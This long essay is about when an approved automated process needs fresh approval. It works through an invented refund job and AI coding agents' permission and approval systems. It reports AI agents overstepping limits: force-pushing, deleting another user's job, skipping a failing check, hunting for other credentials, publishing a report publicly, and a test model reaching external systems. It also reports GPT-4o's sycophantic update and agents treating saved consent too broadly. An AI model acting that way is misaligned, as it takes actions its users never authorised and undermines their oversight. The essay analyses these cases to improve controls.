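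Small changes in the input also matter. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score the same items on different days. Scores changed more from one day to the next than between two runs on the same day, most likely because the items came in a different order. After 25 days, four of the chatbot set-ups' scores for presidential actions had moved by 0.46 to 0.62 on average. On any one day, the same set-ups differed from other models by 0.67 to 0.88, so replacing the model would probably have changed the scores more than 25 days of drift did.

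Reading an amount from a refund request is easier than judging a moral dilemma, so the refund job should vary less. But it handles about 120 small requests a night, so if even 2.5% of its readings varied, three would differ each night. If any difference ended the approval, it would end within one night.

The shop needs a tolerance instead. Suppose the March model misread one amount in 1,000, and the manager accepted that. Before each run, the shop could have the live model read 200 randomly chosen past requests and compare its readings with the correct amounts. If a single mistake stops the job, it will stop on 18% of nights even if the model is no worse than it was in March. If it takes two mistakes, a false alarm will come about once in 57 nights. A new model that misreads one amount in 100 would fail the two-mistake test on 60% of nights, so the shop would have a 93% chance of catching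 it within three nights.

If the model reads €48 as €480, the claim goes to a person, who spends a few minutes on it, but if it reads €480 as €48, the claim gets past the limit. The shop could allow a few mistakes that send claims to a person unnecessarily and stop the job the first time a mistake lets a claim past the limit.

A tolerance is for differences that nobody can explain. If the shop knows that the supplier has replaced the model, it should keep the job off until someone has tested the new model properly, rather than wait for mistakes to appear in a nightly sample. The approval can stand if the test results are within what the manager accepted. A change in the software around the model, like the one Huang may have found, will often come without notice, and then the nightly sample is the best the shop can do.

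For changes in the inputs, the test is instead whether the manager would have expected them. After Christmas, the job might receive 300 small requests in a night instead of 120. At an average of €25 each, they would total €7,500, so the €4,500 cap would stop the job partway through. The approval still holds because busy nights are a normal part of running a shop. The manager can decide whether to raise the cap for January.

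The British customers in the table are harder to fit under the old approval. A £49 refund is worth more than €50, but the job reads only the number 49 and pays it. The code and the model work exactly as they did in March, but the job now goes beyond what the manager approved.

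## What does an approval cover when an AI agent runs the process unattended?

The refund job follows the same steps every night, so the manager could have read all of them in March. An AI agent chooses its steps as it goes. In change E, a developer asked for faster payment code, and the agent decided which files to edit and which commands to run. Some of those actions needed permission, which the developer may have given weeks earlier while working on something else.

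### Once, for a session, or from now on

According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, approvals in Claude Code last for different lengths of time. The agent can read files without asking. When it needs to edit one, the user can approve that edit or all edits until the session ends. When it needs to run a command, the user can approve it once or choose "don't ask again", which saves an allow rule, a setting with no end date that lets the agent take a class of actions without asking.

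Anthropic explains that the rule normally applies to every later session in the same repository and works by comparing text. An asterisk stands for anything, so `git log *` allows only the Git command that lists past commits, while `git *` allows every Git command. The "don't ask again" option appears only if the prompt can show everything the rule would allow, so a user who saves a rule this way has at least had the chance to read it.

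OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates what Codex is technically able to do from when it has to ask. By default, a sandbox (restrictions that the operating system enforces) keeps Codex from changing files outside the project's folder or using the network. In a project under version control, the recommended setting lets Codex edit files and run commands inside the folder without asking, but it asks before going further. The approval therefore applies mainly to a list of powers, while Claude Code's allow rules apply to the wording of a command.

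### What a rule for "npm test" allows

JavaScript developers use a tool called npm to run a project's scripts. The command `npm test` runs whatever the project's files currently list under "test". Suppose the following happens at the shop:

1. On 10 March, the agent asks to run `npm test`, which at this point checks the refund code against 60 invented claims. The developer chooses "don't ask again", and Claude Code saves a rule for `npm test *`.
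2. In May, the developer asks for faster payment code and approves file edits for the session. The agent rewrites the code and adds a speed test that puts 200 claims of €20 through the job. By mistake, the speed test uses the live payment service.
3. The agent runs `npm test`. The text matches the rule from March, so no prompt appears.
4. The script pays out €4,000 to real customers.

The rule still applied after the change, as any approval attached to a name would. But here the agent can also rewrite the script it has permission to run. A rule for `python *` is broader still, since the agent can write a new Python program and run it straight away.

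For change E, the rule from March allows the agent to run the tests, but it isn't evidence that anybody accepted the new tests, the new payment code or a live payment.

Checking a hash of the test script as well would mean constant prompts, because developers and agents change tests all the time. Limiting what the script can access makes more sense. Anthropic recommends using a sandbox to restrict file and network access when the restrictions shouldn't depend on how a command is worded. With Codex's default settings, step 4 would fail because the script couldn't reach the payment service. The shop could also keep the live payment key off its developers' computers.

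### How many people have broad rules?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). Five percent allowed any shell command. Another 43% had a rule for an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing any shell command.

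The wording is unclear about whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. On the first reading, nearly half of all users had a rule that allows almost anything, and on the second, about 24% did. Either would be a lot of people, and Anthropic says the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

Some 62% of users had also either chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command or used a mode that skips permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode. Anthropic published these figures to support a product decision, so it had a reason to pick striking ones, but they are counts of settings, not opinions.

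Anthropic decided to make "auto mode" the default on several of its plans. This mode replaces most approval prompts with an automated check. It also suspends broad allow rules, because they would let commands skip the check. Narrow rules, such as one for running a code formatter, stay in effect. The user's settings file doesn't change, and the broad rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

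Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds that many users had created the broad rules for convenience while approving other actions by hand. A user who is approving actions by hand is at the keyboard and can interrupt the agent. Setting the rules aside treats the user's presence as a condition of the approval. That seems right, because a developer who allowed every Python program while watching the screen hasn't agreed to let every Python program run unattended at 02:00.

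### Agents that run on a timer

A user who schedules an agent has to decide its limits beforehand. Anthropic's earlier instructions for Claude Code's scheduled runs said that the agent would run without approval prompts and could use every tool of a connected service, including tools that change data. Anyone who scheduled a task under those rules approved a process that never waited for a person. The same task may now stop overnight, which is probably safer, but the user didn't make that change.

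In both versions, the main limits are the repositories the user selects, the network access they allow and the connectors they include. Connectors are links to outside services, such as a team's chat or its list of reported bugs. A new task includes all of the user's connectors unless the user removes some. Suppose a developer connected the customer database to investigate a complaint and later schedules a task to tidy the refund job's code, leaving the connectors unchanged. The task can also read the bank details in that database, so change F has happened without an administrator granting any new access. Anything the task does through these services appears under the developer's name.

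OpenAI's two kinds of scheduled agent handle approvals differently. According to OpenAI's *Automations*, Codex automations run with approvals switched off where the organisation's policy allows it, and any action that needs more access than the sandbox gives will fail. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes tasks that pause when an action needs approval. Sending a message or changing data in another service may need approval.

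| Product | What happens if an action needs approval at 02:00 | What the user limits beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code scheduled tasks | An automated check usually decides, but some runs wait for a person | Repositories, network access, connectors |
| Codex automations | The action fails, where policy allows runs without approvals | The sandbox, and any commands allowed outside it |
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | The task pauses until the user reviews the action | Permissions of the connected apps |

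Suppose an agent is handling 120 refund requests for the shop, and the third needs approval. If the action fails, the agent can move on and pay the remaining 117. If the whole task pauses, those 117 customers wait until someone wakes up. If a check decides instead, nobody waits, but some wrong payments may go out. Letting the action fail is the best of the three options for this job, provided the agent leaves a list of the refunds it couldn't make.

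GitHub's Copilot agent can also run hourly, daily or weekly. The user picks the tools it may use, such as one for creating pull requests, according to GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026). An agent with only that tool could propose change E overnight, but someone else would have to merge it.

Two features of Cursor's automations make it harder to tell what a person approved. An automation can run under its creator's account or under a shared team account, though only team admins can choose the shared one. If colleagues can edit an automation that runs under its creator's account, it may use the creator's access to follow instructions the creator didn't write. Cursor also gives these agents a memory of past runs so that they can improve over time. The hundredth run may therefore differ from the first even if nobody has changed the instructions, model or settings.

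### Reading consent

An agent can often do far more than the user asked for, so it has to work out what the user agreed to. Under Anthropic's rule, a user's request authorises only what it states, and anything the agent decides to do on its own is unauthorised until the user approves it.

A question is therefore not an instruction. In Anthropic's example, a user who asks "can we fix this?" hasn't told the agent to fix anything. If someone in finance asks the agent "could we raise the refund limit to €500?", the agent should explain what that would involve. If it makes change B instead, it has treated a question as an approval, and the person who asked had no authority to approve the change.

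Approval of one action also doesn't cover a similar one. A developer might let the agent delete an old test database, and a week later the agent might find another that looks just as old but belongs to a colleague. In a comparable example of overreach, which Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared group of computers, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

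People at work often rely on precedent, but doing so is riskier for an agent. If the manager has approved nine €60 refunds for late deliveries, a sensible clerk will probably stop asking. But the clerk knows the manager and has some idea what the nine cases had in common, and the manager can see the clerk's habit forming and correct it. An agent's guess about the pattern may go unnoticed until it causes a mistake. If the manager does want late deliveries refunded automatically up to €60, they can say so in one sentence, which creates a standing approval with a stated limit.

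Restrictions, by contrast, stay in force. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, if a user tells Claude Code to wait for a review before deploying code, the instruction holds until the user lifts it in a later message, even if the agent concludes that the review has happened. Shortening a long conversation can remove the message, so Anthropic recommends that users who need a guarantee save a rule forbidding the action.

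Judging what a user has authorised is hard even for a system built to do it. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated check missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which its agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the check, so the result doesn't describe its current error rate.

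In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly accepted something the user had said or approved earlier as consent to that particular action. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent took this to include a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code and can destroy other people's work. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

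An agent is probably most likely to interpret consent broadly when it runs unattended, because it can't ask for approval and its saved instructions don't count as consent.

Other people's words don't count as approval either. When another program starts a Claude Code task and sends text with it, the agent receives that text labelled as untrusted and is told not to follow instructions in it unless the saved instructions say to. A refund agent needs the same rule, because sooner or later a customer will write "your manager has already approved this" in a request.

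### Can authority grow when one agent instructs another?

Agents often divide work by starting other agents, called subagents, and giving them instructions. Anthropic points out that these instructions reach the subagent in the place where a user's message would normally be, so the task looks fully authorised even if no user asked for it.

Suppose the agent that reads refund requests may approve payments under €50, and a second agent controls an account that can pay up to €1,000. The first agent reads a convincing complaint and tells the second to pay €430. If the second agent treats this as an instruction from the shop, it pays. Each agent has done only what its own software allows, but together they have made a payment that the manager reserved for a person.

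Anthropic's published rules are meant to prevent this. Before a subagent starts, its delegated task is compared with what the user asked for. The subagent's actions are then subject to the same rules as the first agent's, even if its configuration specifies looser ones. Under the general principle that a subagent can have no more authority than the agent that instructed it, the second agent's limit for this task would be €50, whatever its account allows.

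A €50 limit on each payment isn't quite enough when agents can share out a task. The first agent could split a €430 claim equally among nine subagents, each of which would pay the customer about €47.78. Every payment is under the limit, but the customer still gets €430. The shop's payment system, rather than any one agent, has to apply the limit to the whole claim and count all the agents' payments together.

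When a ChatGPT user shares a scheduled task, the link contains the instructions and the schedule but none of the creator's passwords, files or access to other services. The recipient's copy runs with the recipient's own access, so the instructions may end up with more power than they had before. If a trainee writes a task that sorts the refund inbox and the head of finance schedules a copy, the copy runs with the head of finance's access. OpenAI lets recipients read the instructions before scheduling a copy, and later changes to the original don't alter existing copies. The head of finance therefore approves a fixed text, which is better than approving one that the trainee can later change.

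### Should an agent repair its own job?

Agents can already change the processes they run. OpenAI's examples for Codex include an automation that looks through the past day's sessions and rewrites its own "skills" (saved instructions for particular kinds of work), and another that finds and fixes a bug in the user's recent code. GitHub's examples include a nightly automation that looks for failing tests, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request.

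Suppose the payment service renames a field from "amount" to "value" on the Friday before a bank holiday. The refund job stops that night and stays down through Sunday, leaving about 360 customers waiting for €9,000 in total. An agent could have found the new name in the service's documentation, changed one word and run the tests within minutes. Stopping has a downside too, and it falls on customers who had no say in the shop's approval rules. You can also argue that the repair respects the manager's decision better than the stoppage does, because the manager approved a job that pays refunds. Similarly, under the FDA's guidance on device software, a fix that only restores the cleared specification usually needs no new submission.

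The case for stopping is that an agent may not be able to tell a fault from a safeguard. The nightly cap of €4,500 also stops the job, and it looks much like a fault to an agent with instructions to get the refunds out. Anthropic's examples of overreach show agents making this kind of mistake:

- A check failed before a release, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.
- An agent couldn't log in to a service, so it searched the computer for other credentials it could use.
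- An upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.

In each case, the agent was solving the immediate problem. Anthropic uses the first two cases to illustrate what its check should block, and reports that the check did stop the third. A bad repair can also persist when nobody is watching. If the agent commits its fix to the main branch, the next run starts from that code, and any further repair builds on it. An agent that edits its own instructions every night could make 30 edits in a month without anyone reading them.

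Codex and Claude Code both already restrict an agent's ability to change its own controls. Codex can't normally write to the configuration folder in its own project. Claude Code treats edits to its own settings as sensitive even when an allow rule covers them, and its auto mode by default blocks the agent from approving its own pull request or switching off automated tests. An agent that can loosen its own limits effectively has none, so the refund agent shouldn't be able to edit the €50 limit, the cap, the tests or its own permissions, however good its reasons sound.

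For the payment code itself, the best arrangement is to let the agent do everything except deploy the fix. It can find the cause, write the fix on a separate branch, run the tests and have a draft pull request ready by morning. It can also restart the approved version, which needs no new approval because its code hasn't changed. Anthropic suggests this division for handling alerts, where the agent proposes a fix and the on-call engineer reviews it.

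If a shop can't go a whole weekend without paying refunds, the manager's plan could also let a repair run before anyone reviews it, provided it passes the replay, limit and access tests. The repair would handle only a tenth of the requests, and the plan's cap of €450 a night would apply. Over the bank holiday weekend, about 36 of the 360 customers would get their money on time, and the reviewer would have those real payments to check. The other customers would still have to wait, so the shop might do better to pay someone to be on call.

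## Who authorises the release of a changed version?

Suppose an agent leaves a repair for the refund job as a draft pull request, and a developer reads it at 09:00 and finds nothing wrong. The shop still has to decide whether the repair goes live that night, and the developer may not be the right person to authorise that release.

Whoever authorises the release has to consider when the repair goes live, which machines it runs on, how many customers it reaches at first and what happens if it fails. Installing a correct repair could still be a mistake just before Christmas, when the only person who understands it is on holiday.

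### Gates and separate approvers

Many organisations put a deployment gate between accepting code and releasing it. The gate blocks a version until it meets set conditions, such as passing certain tests and getting a named person's consent. For AI agents, Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, recommends gates that get stricter as the risk rises. Its *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* puts automated tests first, so nobody spends time on a version that fails them. Low-risk changes then need no human approval, medium-risk ones need a colleague's review, and high-risk ones need several people to agree, including the technical lead and the business owner.

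The refund job isn't an agent, but most of its changes have a rough equivalent in AWS's scheme.

| Change | Closest category at AWS | Who would authorise the release |
|---|---|---|
| A. Log message | Low risk (logging adjustments) | Nobody, if the tests pass |
| B. Limit of €500 | High risk (changes to safeguards) | Technical lead and manager |
| C. Library update | Not listed | Nobody, if the manager's plan covers it |
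| D. New model, same name | High risk (model changes) | Technical lead and manager, if they find out |
| E. Rewrite by an AI agent | Not listed | At least a second developer, or the manager's plan |
| F. Bank details | Medium or high risk (new tools) | Technical lead and manager, to be safe |

AWS also suggests that when an approver doesn't answer, low-risk changes could go through automatically after a time limit, while riskier ones go to a backup approver. The backup is a good idea, but automatic approval is harder to defend, because if a change needed a person's judgement, it would be released without it.

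The approver should normally be someone other than the author. An author who misunderstood the refund policy when writing the code will probably miss the mistake when checking it, and a dishonest author could approve refunds to themselves. With E, the developer who asked the agent for faster code is almost an author too, since they chose the goal and presumably want the result to go live. A second copy of the same AI model may miss the same errors as the first. If the shop has only one developer, the manager can still authorise the release from the test results without reading the code.

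Whoever authorises a release can approve it in stages rather than for everyone at once. Under the manager's plan, a new version handles only about 36 requests in its first three nights. A fault that affects one request in ten has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in those 36, but a fault that affects one in 100 has only a 30% chance. The first stage therefore catches frequent faults fairly reliably but will probably miss rare ones, and it catches either kind only if somebody checks the results before the next stage.

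### Knight Capital's eighth server

In 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing new code on seven of its eight servers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, investigated. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives this sequence:

1. Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003.
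2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg at the same time.
4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed the eighth.
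5. On 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which had lost its counter and so kept sending orders long after it should have stopped.

Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in about 45 minutes. Reading the new code more carefully wouldn't have helped, because the fault was in code Knight had left on the eighth server. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the event. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

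If the release authorisation includes the hash of the new version, a program could also do this check by comparing that hash with the hash of the files on every server before any of them starts work, and the eighth server would have failed the check at once.

Releasing code in stages tests the new version only if it does real work during those stages. Knight released its code in stages, but that didn't protect it. The exchange's programme hadn't started, so there were no live orders of the new kind to show that one server was different.

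Before the market opened that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

### Emergency changes

While the bad orders were still going out, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made things worse, because incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Going back to an old version is also a release, and people under pressure may give it less thought than any other release. The refund plan relies on switching back to the previous version, so the shop should test the switch before it needs it. AWS recommends testing such reversals every three months.

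Stanford's emergency rule, which allows review after the change, makes sense when waiting would do more harm than a hasty fix. But stopping a process is usually safer than changing it, so the shop could let more people stop a process than change it. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

At the shop, anyone on call might be allowed to stop the refund job at any hour without asking. Suppose the job starts paying some customers twice at 02:10. The developer on call stops it, finds the fault and writes a one-line fix. They could then wait for the manager to approve the fix, since a refund that arrives a day late does little harm. If the job unlocked hotel rooms for guests, the developer might reasonably install the fix at once and ask for approval in the morning.

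An emergency authorisation should expire soon, for example at noon the next day, unless the manager approves the fix. Otherwise a hurried repair could become permanent just because everybody forgot about it. The manager should also ask whether there really was an emergency, because developers could use the emergency route to avoid the ordinary one.

### A named person for trading algorithms

Under Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), a person designated by a firm's senior management must authorise the deployment of a trading algorithm and separately authorise each "substantial update" to it.

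This duty applies only to algorithms that lead to the execution of orders, so it doesn't cover a program that only suggests trades to a person. Before deployment, the firm must also set limits on things like the value and number of orders. It must keep records of who made each material change and who approved it. Buying the software from a supplier doesn't reduce the firm's responsibility.

Article 11 adds a broader duty. A designated person must review any material change to the live trading environment before it is made, and larger changes need a deeper review. This could include a change to a server or data feed that doesn't alter the algorithm. At Knight, the rule would presumably have required a review before the installation, but that review couldn't have shown that a technician would later miss a server.

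Articles 5, 6 and 11 of the regulation refer to a "substantial update", a "material update" and a "material change" without explaining how they differ, so firms have to decide that themselves. Article 5 also doesn't expressly require someone other than an update's author to authorise it. The regulation does separate trading desks from risk control and compliance, and one of its stated aims is to reduce dependence on a single person.

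Its main strength is that a named person always has to take responsibility for the decision. If the shop copied it, the manager would be the designated person for the refund job, with a named deputy for holidays. The finance team couldn't then raise the limit to €500 just because everyone had seemed happy with the idea.

### How AI laboratories decide

AI laboratories release new versions of their models every few months and often improve existing ones in between. The largest laboratories publish safety frameworks that describe how they assess the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, before a release.

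OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires models within its scope to undergo automated evaluations before deployment. If the results suggest that a model may have reached a new tier of risk, OpenAI looks at further evidence, such as tests by human experts. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out.

OpenAI also treats a single round of capability tests as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because people later find better ways to use the model and build better software around it. An evaluation can therefore become outdated even if the model stays the same.

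At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. This separates the people who assess the risk from those who accept it, though they all work for the company that wants to release the model. These arrangements may change soon. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing a new version of its main safety framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal tests.

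Anthropic relies more on periodic risk reports, which assess its models as they stand when the report comes out. A footnote to the recommendations for the industry in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, instead of each release needing its own. Like a pre-approved change, this avoids repeating work for a minor update, but somebody still has to establish that the new model belongs in the category, which can be hard without testing it.

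Some of Anthropic's decisions need higher approval. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the February 2026 version of the policy. Under it, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, must approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. The extra approval is sensible because it is tempting for a company to justify a risk by pointing out that its competitors are taking it anyway. An independent reviewer also becomes involved if a model counts as "highly capable" and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report.

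Anthropic issued five versions of this policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so checking whether a past release followed the rules requires knowing which version applied at the time.

### What the law requires for a modified model

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The largest developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The Act doesn't define "substantially modified", and developers don't need the state's permission to deploy.

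The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must explain in writing why they consider a model's most serious risks acceptable. They must update that explanation if something materially undermines it, such as further training or new tools that make the model more capable. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

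OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy both sets of rules. In it, the company commits to recording foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a model might no longer hold. The refund manager could have done the same on 2 March by writing, "This approval assumes that the model misreads no more than one amount in 1,000 and that all claims are in euros." That note would have made it easier to decide whether the approval still covered the new model and the British customers.

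SB 53 and the Code are mainly about catastrophic or systemic risks. A company could comply with both and still release an update that makes its chatbot worse for ordinary users.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

OpenAI released an update like that in April 2025. It made GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

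According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update went through the usual release process. OpenAI ran its standard evaluations and safety tests, asked experts to try the model, and gave it to a small group of users. The evaluations generally looked good and the users seemed to like it. Some of the experts thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to check their concern. It decided to launch the update and later called the decision "the wrong call".

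The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, but its tests didn't measure sycophancy.

The trial with a small group of users didn't help for a similar reason. If people enjoy flattery, a more flattering model will do well in a trial that measures what people enjoy. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the result.

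The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change was a reasonable emergency measure because it was quick and made the model behave more like the version OpenAI had already accepted.

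OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and problems with honesty, reliability or personality could block a release even if the numbers looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to experts' impressions.
- Some updates would go first to users who had volunteered to test them.
- It would announce even subtle updates. It hadn't announced this one in advance because it expected the effects to be small.

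The last promise matters most to a business like the refund shop, since anyone using ChatGPT that week had received a different model under the same name. The first is harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework covers four kinds of severe risk: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its examples of manipulation include election interference, and OpenAI prefers to handle such risks by monitoring models after release. An overly agreeable chatbot doesn't easily fit any of the four categories, so the promise to block its release depends on OpenAI's separate review of model behaviour.

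### The Grok change that skipped review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, used on the social network X. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.

xAI's statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, called the change unauthorised and acknowledged that whoever made it had got round the company's review process for prompts. xAI didn't name the person or explain how they had done it. A review rule existed, but the live system evidently accepted a prompt that hadn't been through it. A technical gate would have refused to load any prompt without a recorded approval.

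The company announced that it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. Only the checks could prevent an unauthorised change, though the other two measures could help people notice one.

Publishing system prompts soon proved unreliable. In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI blamed a passage in Grok's system prompt. The programmer Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this passage wasn't in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Otherwise, the public may be reviewing a prompt very different from the one Grok is running.

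In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still credited xAI with publishing its prompts regularly. But as of September 2026, the company, now called SpaceXAI, had last updated the prompt collection on its GitHub page on 18 November 2025. Willison (2026) wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major laboratory publishing the prompts for its chat products. It seems much more likely that SpaceXAI has stopped publishing Grok's prompts than that they haven't changed since November 2025. It isn't publicly known whether the internal checks have lasted any better.

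### Did Amazon require senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes?

In March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that the company was tightening its rules. According to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), which summarises the report, senior vice president Dave Treadwell had told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes.

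In a public correction, Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

Other reports suggest that Amazon did tighten its controls on changes. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites internal documents obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell wrote about adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the retail site. The Financial Times also saw an early version of a meeting document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, and a later version without that reference. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* relays reports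 that Amazon temporarily required additional approvals, more documentation and automated checks for about 335 critical systems.

A 90-day rule for changes to critical systems, whether written by people or AI, would be consistent with Amazon's denial that it introduced a rule about AI. The evidence for the reset is second-hand, but it is stronger than the evidence for a lasting requirement for senior sign-off. That claim rests on one newspaper's account of an email, and Amazon flatly denies it. Amazon does confirm that it made peer review mandatory for access to live AWS systems after a disruption at AWS in December 2025.

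A rule based on the importance of the system also seems better. The engineer who followed the outdated wiki hadn't used AI-written code, so a sign-off rule for such code would not have covered the one incident in which Amazon says an AI tool played a part. A rule for critical systems would have required a second person to review the change, and that person might have known that the wiki was wrong.

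## Does asking for approval again catch bad changes?

Re-approval helps only if the reviewer notices what is wrong with a change, as with any rule that makes a second person review changes to critical systems. The shop could send the manager every material change on time, and the manager could still approve a bad one.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

In 2026, Anthropic tested how well people catch a bad request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in which they answered an agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

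Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, which is enough to calculate the rest of this table.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

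Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. People refused 5% of the commands that the check missed, perhaps because those were harder for anyone to recognise. A human approval after an automated one may therefore add less protection than it appears to.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

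The setting was artificial because the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it was deleted. A developer with a real database at risk might read more carefully. The testers also knew it was an evaluation, which could have made them more alert or more confident that nothing bad could happen. Anthropic was also testing its own product, shortly before making it the default.

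The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a useless check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The commands were clearly dangerous, so they weren't hard for a program to catch. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of real actions in which an agent had exceeded its authority. Willison points out that even the 89% result means 11% of the dangerous commands got through.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026, where users did have something at stake. An AI model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. But users choose their own mode,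 and those doing riskier work may prefer to approve actions by hand. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

I trust the size of the gap more than the exact 13.6%. For a change like E, the true figure could be lower, because a faulty payment rule is much harder to spot than a command that wipes a disk.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

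In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. When the agent presents a plan for approval, they reject 39%.

A plan usually describes a whole task in ordinary language, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. A permission prompt covers a single command and often comes in the middle of other work, and Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. The difference in rejection rates suggests that the form and frequency of a request affect how much attention it gets.

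The comparison is imperfect, though. People can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, and disappointing plans are probably much more common than dangerous commands. Someone who rejects four plans in ten might still approve the one that would delete customer records.

The approval rate for prompts is also hard to interpret, because a careful developer can have the same rate as one who rejects requests at random. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous, and two developers each approve 970 of them. The first rejects all 10 dangerous requests and 20 harmless but unhelpful ones. The second rejects 30 at random, which stops only 0.3 dangerous requests on average. Both have an approval rate of 97%.

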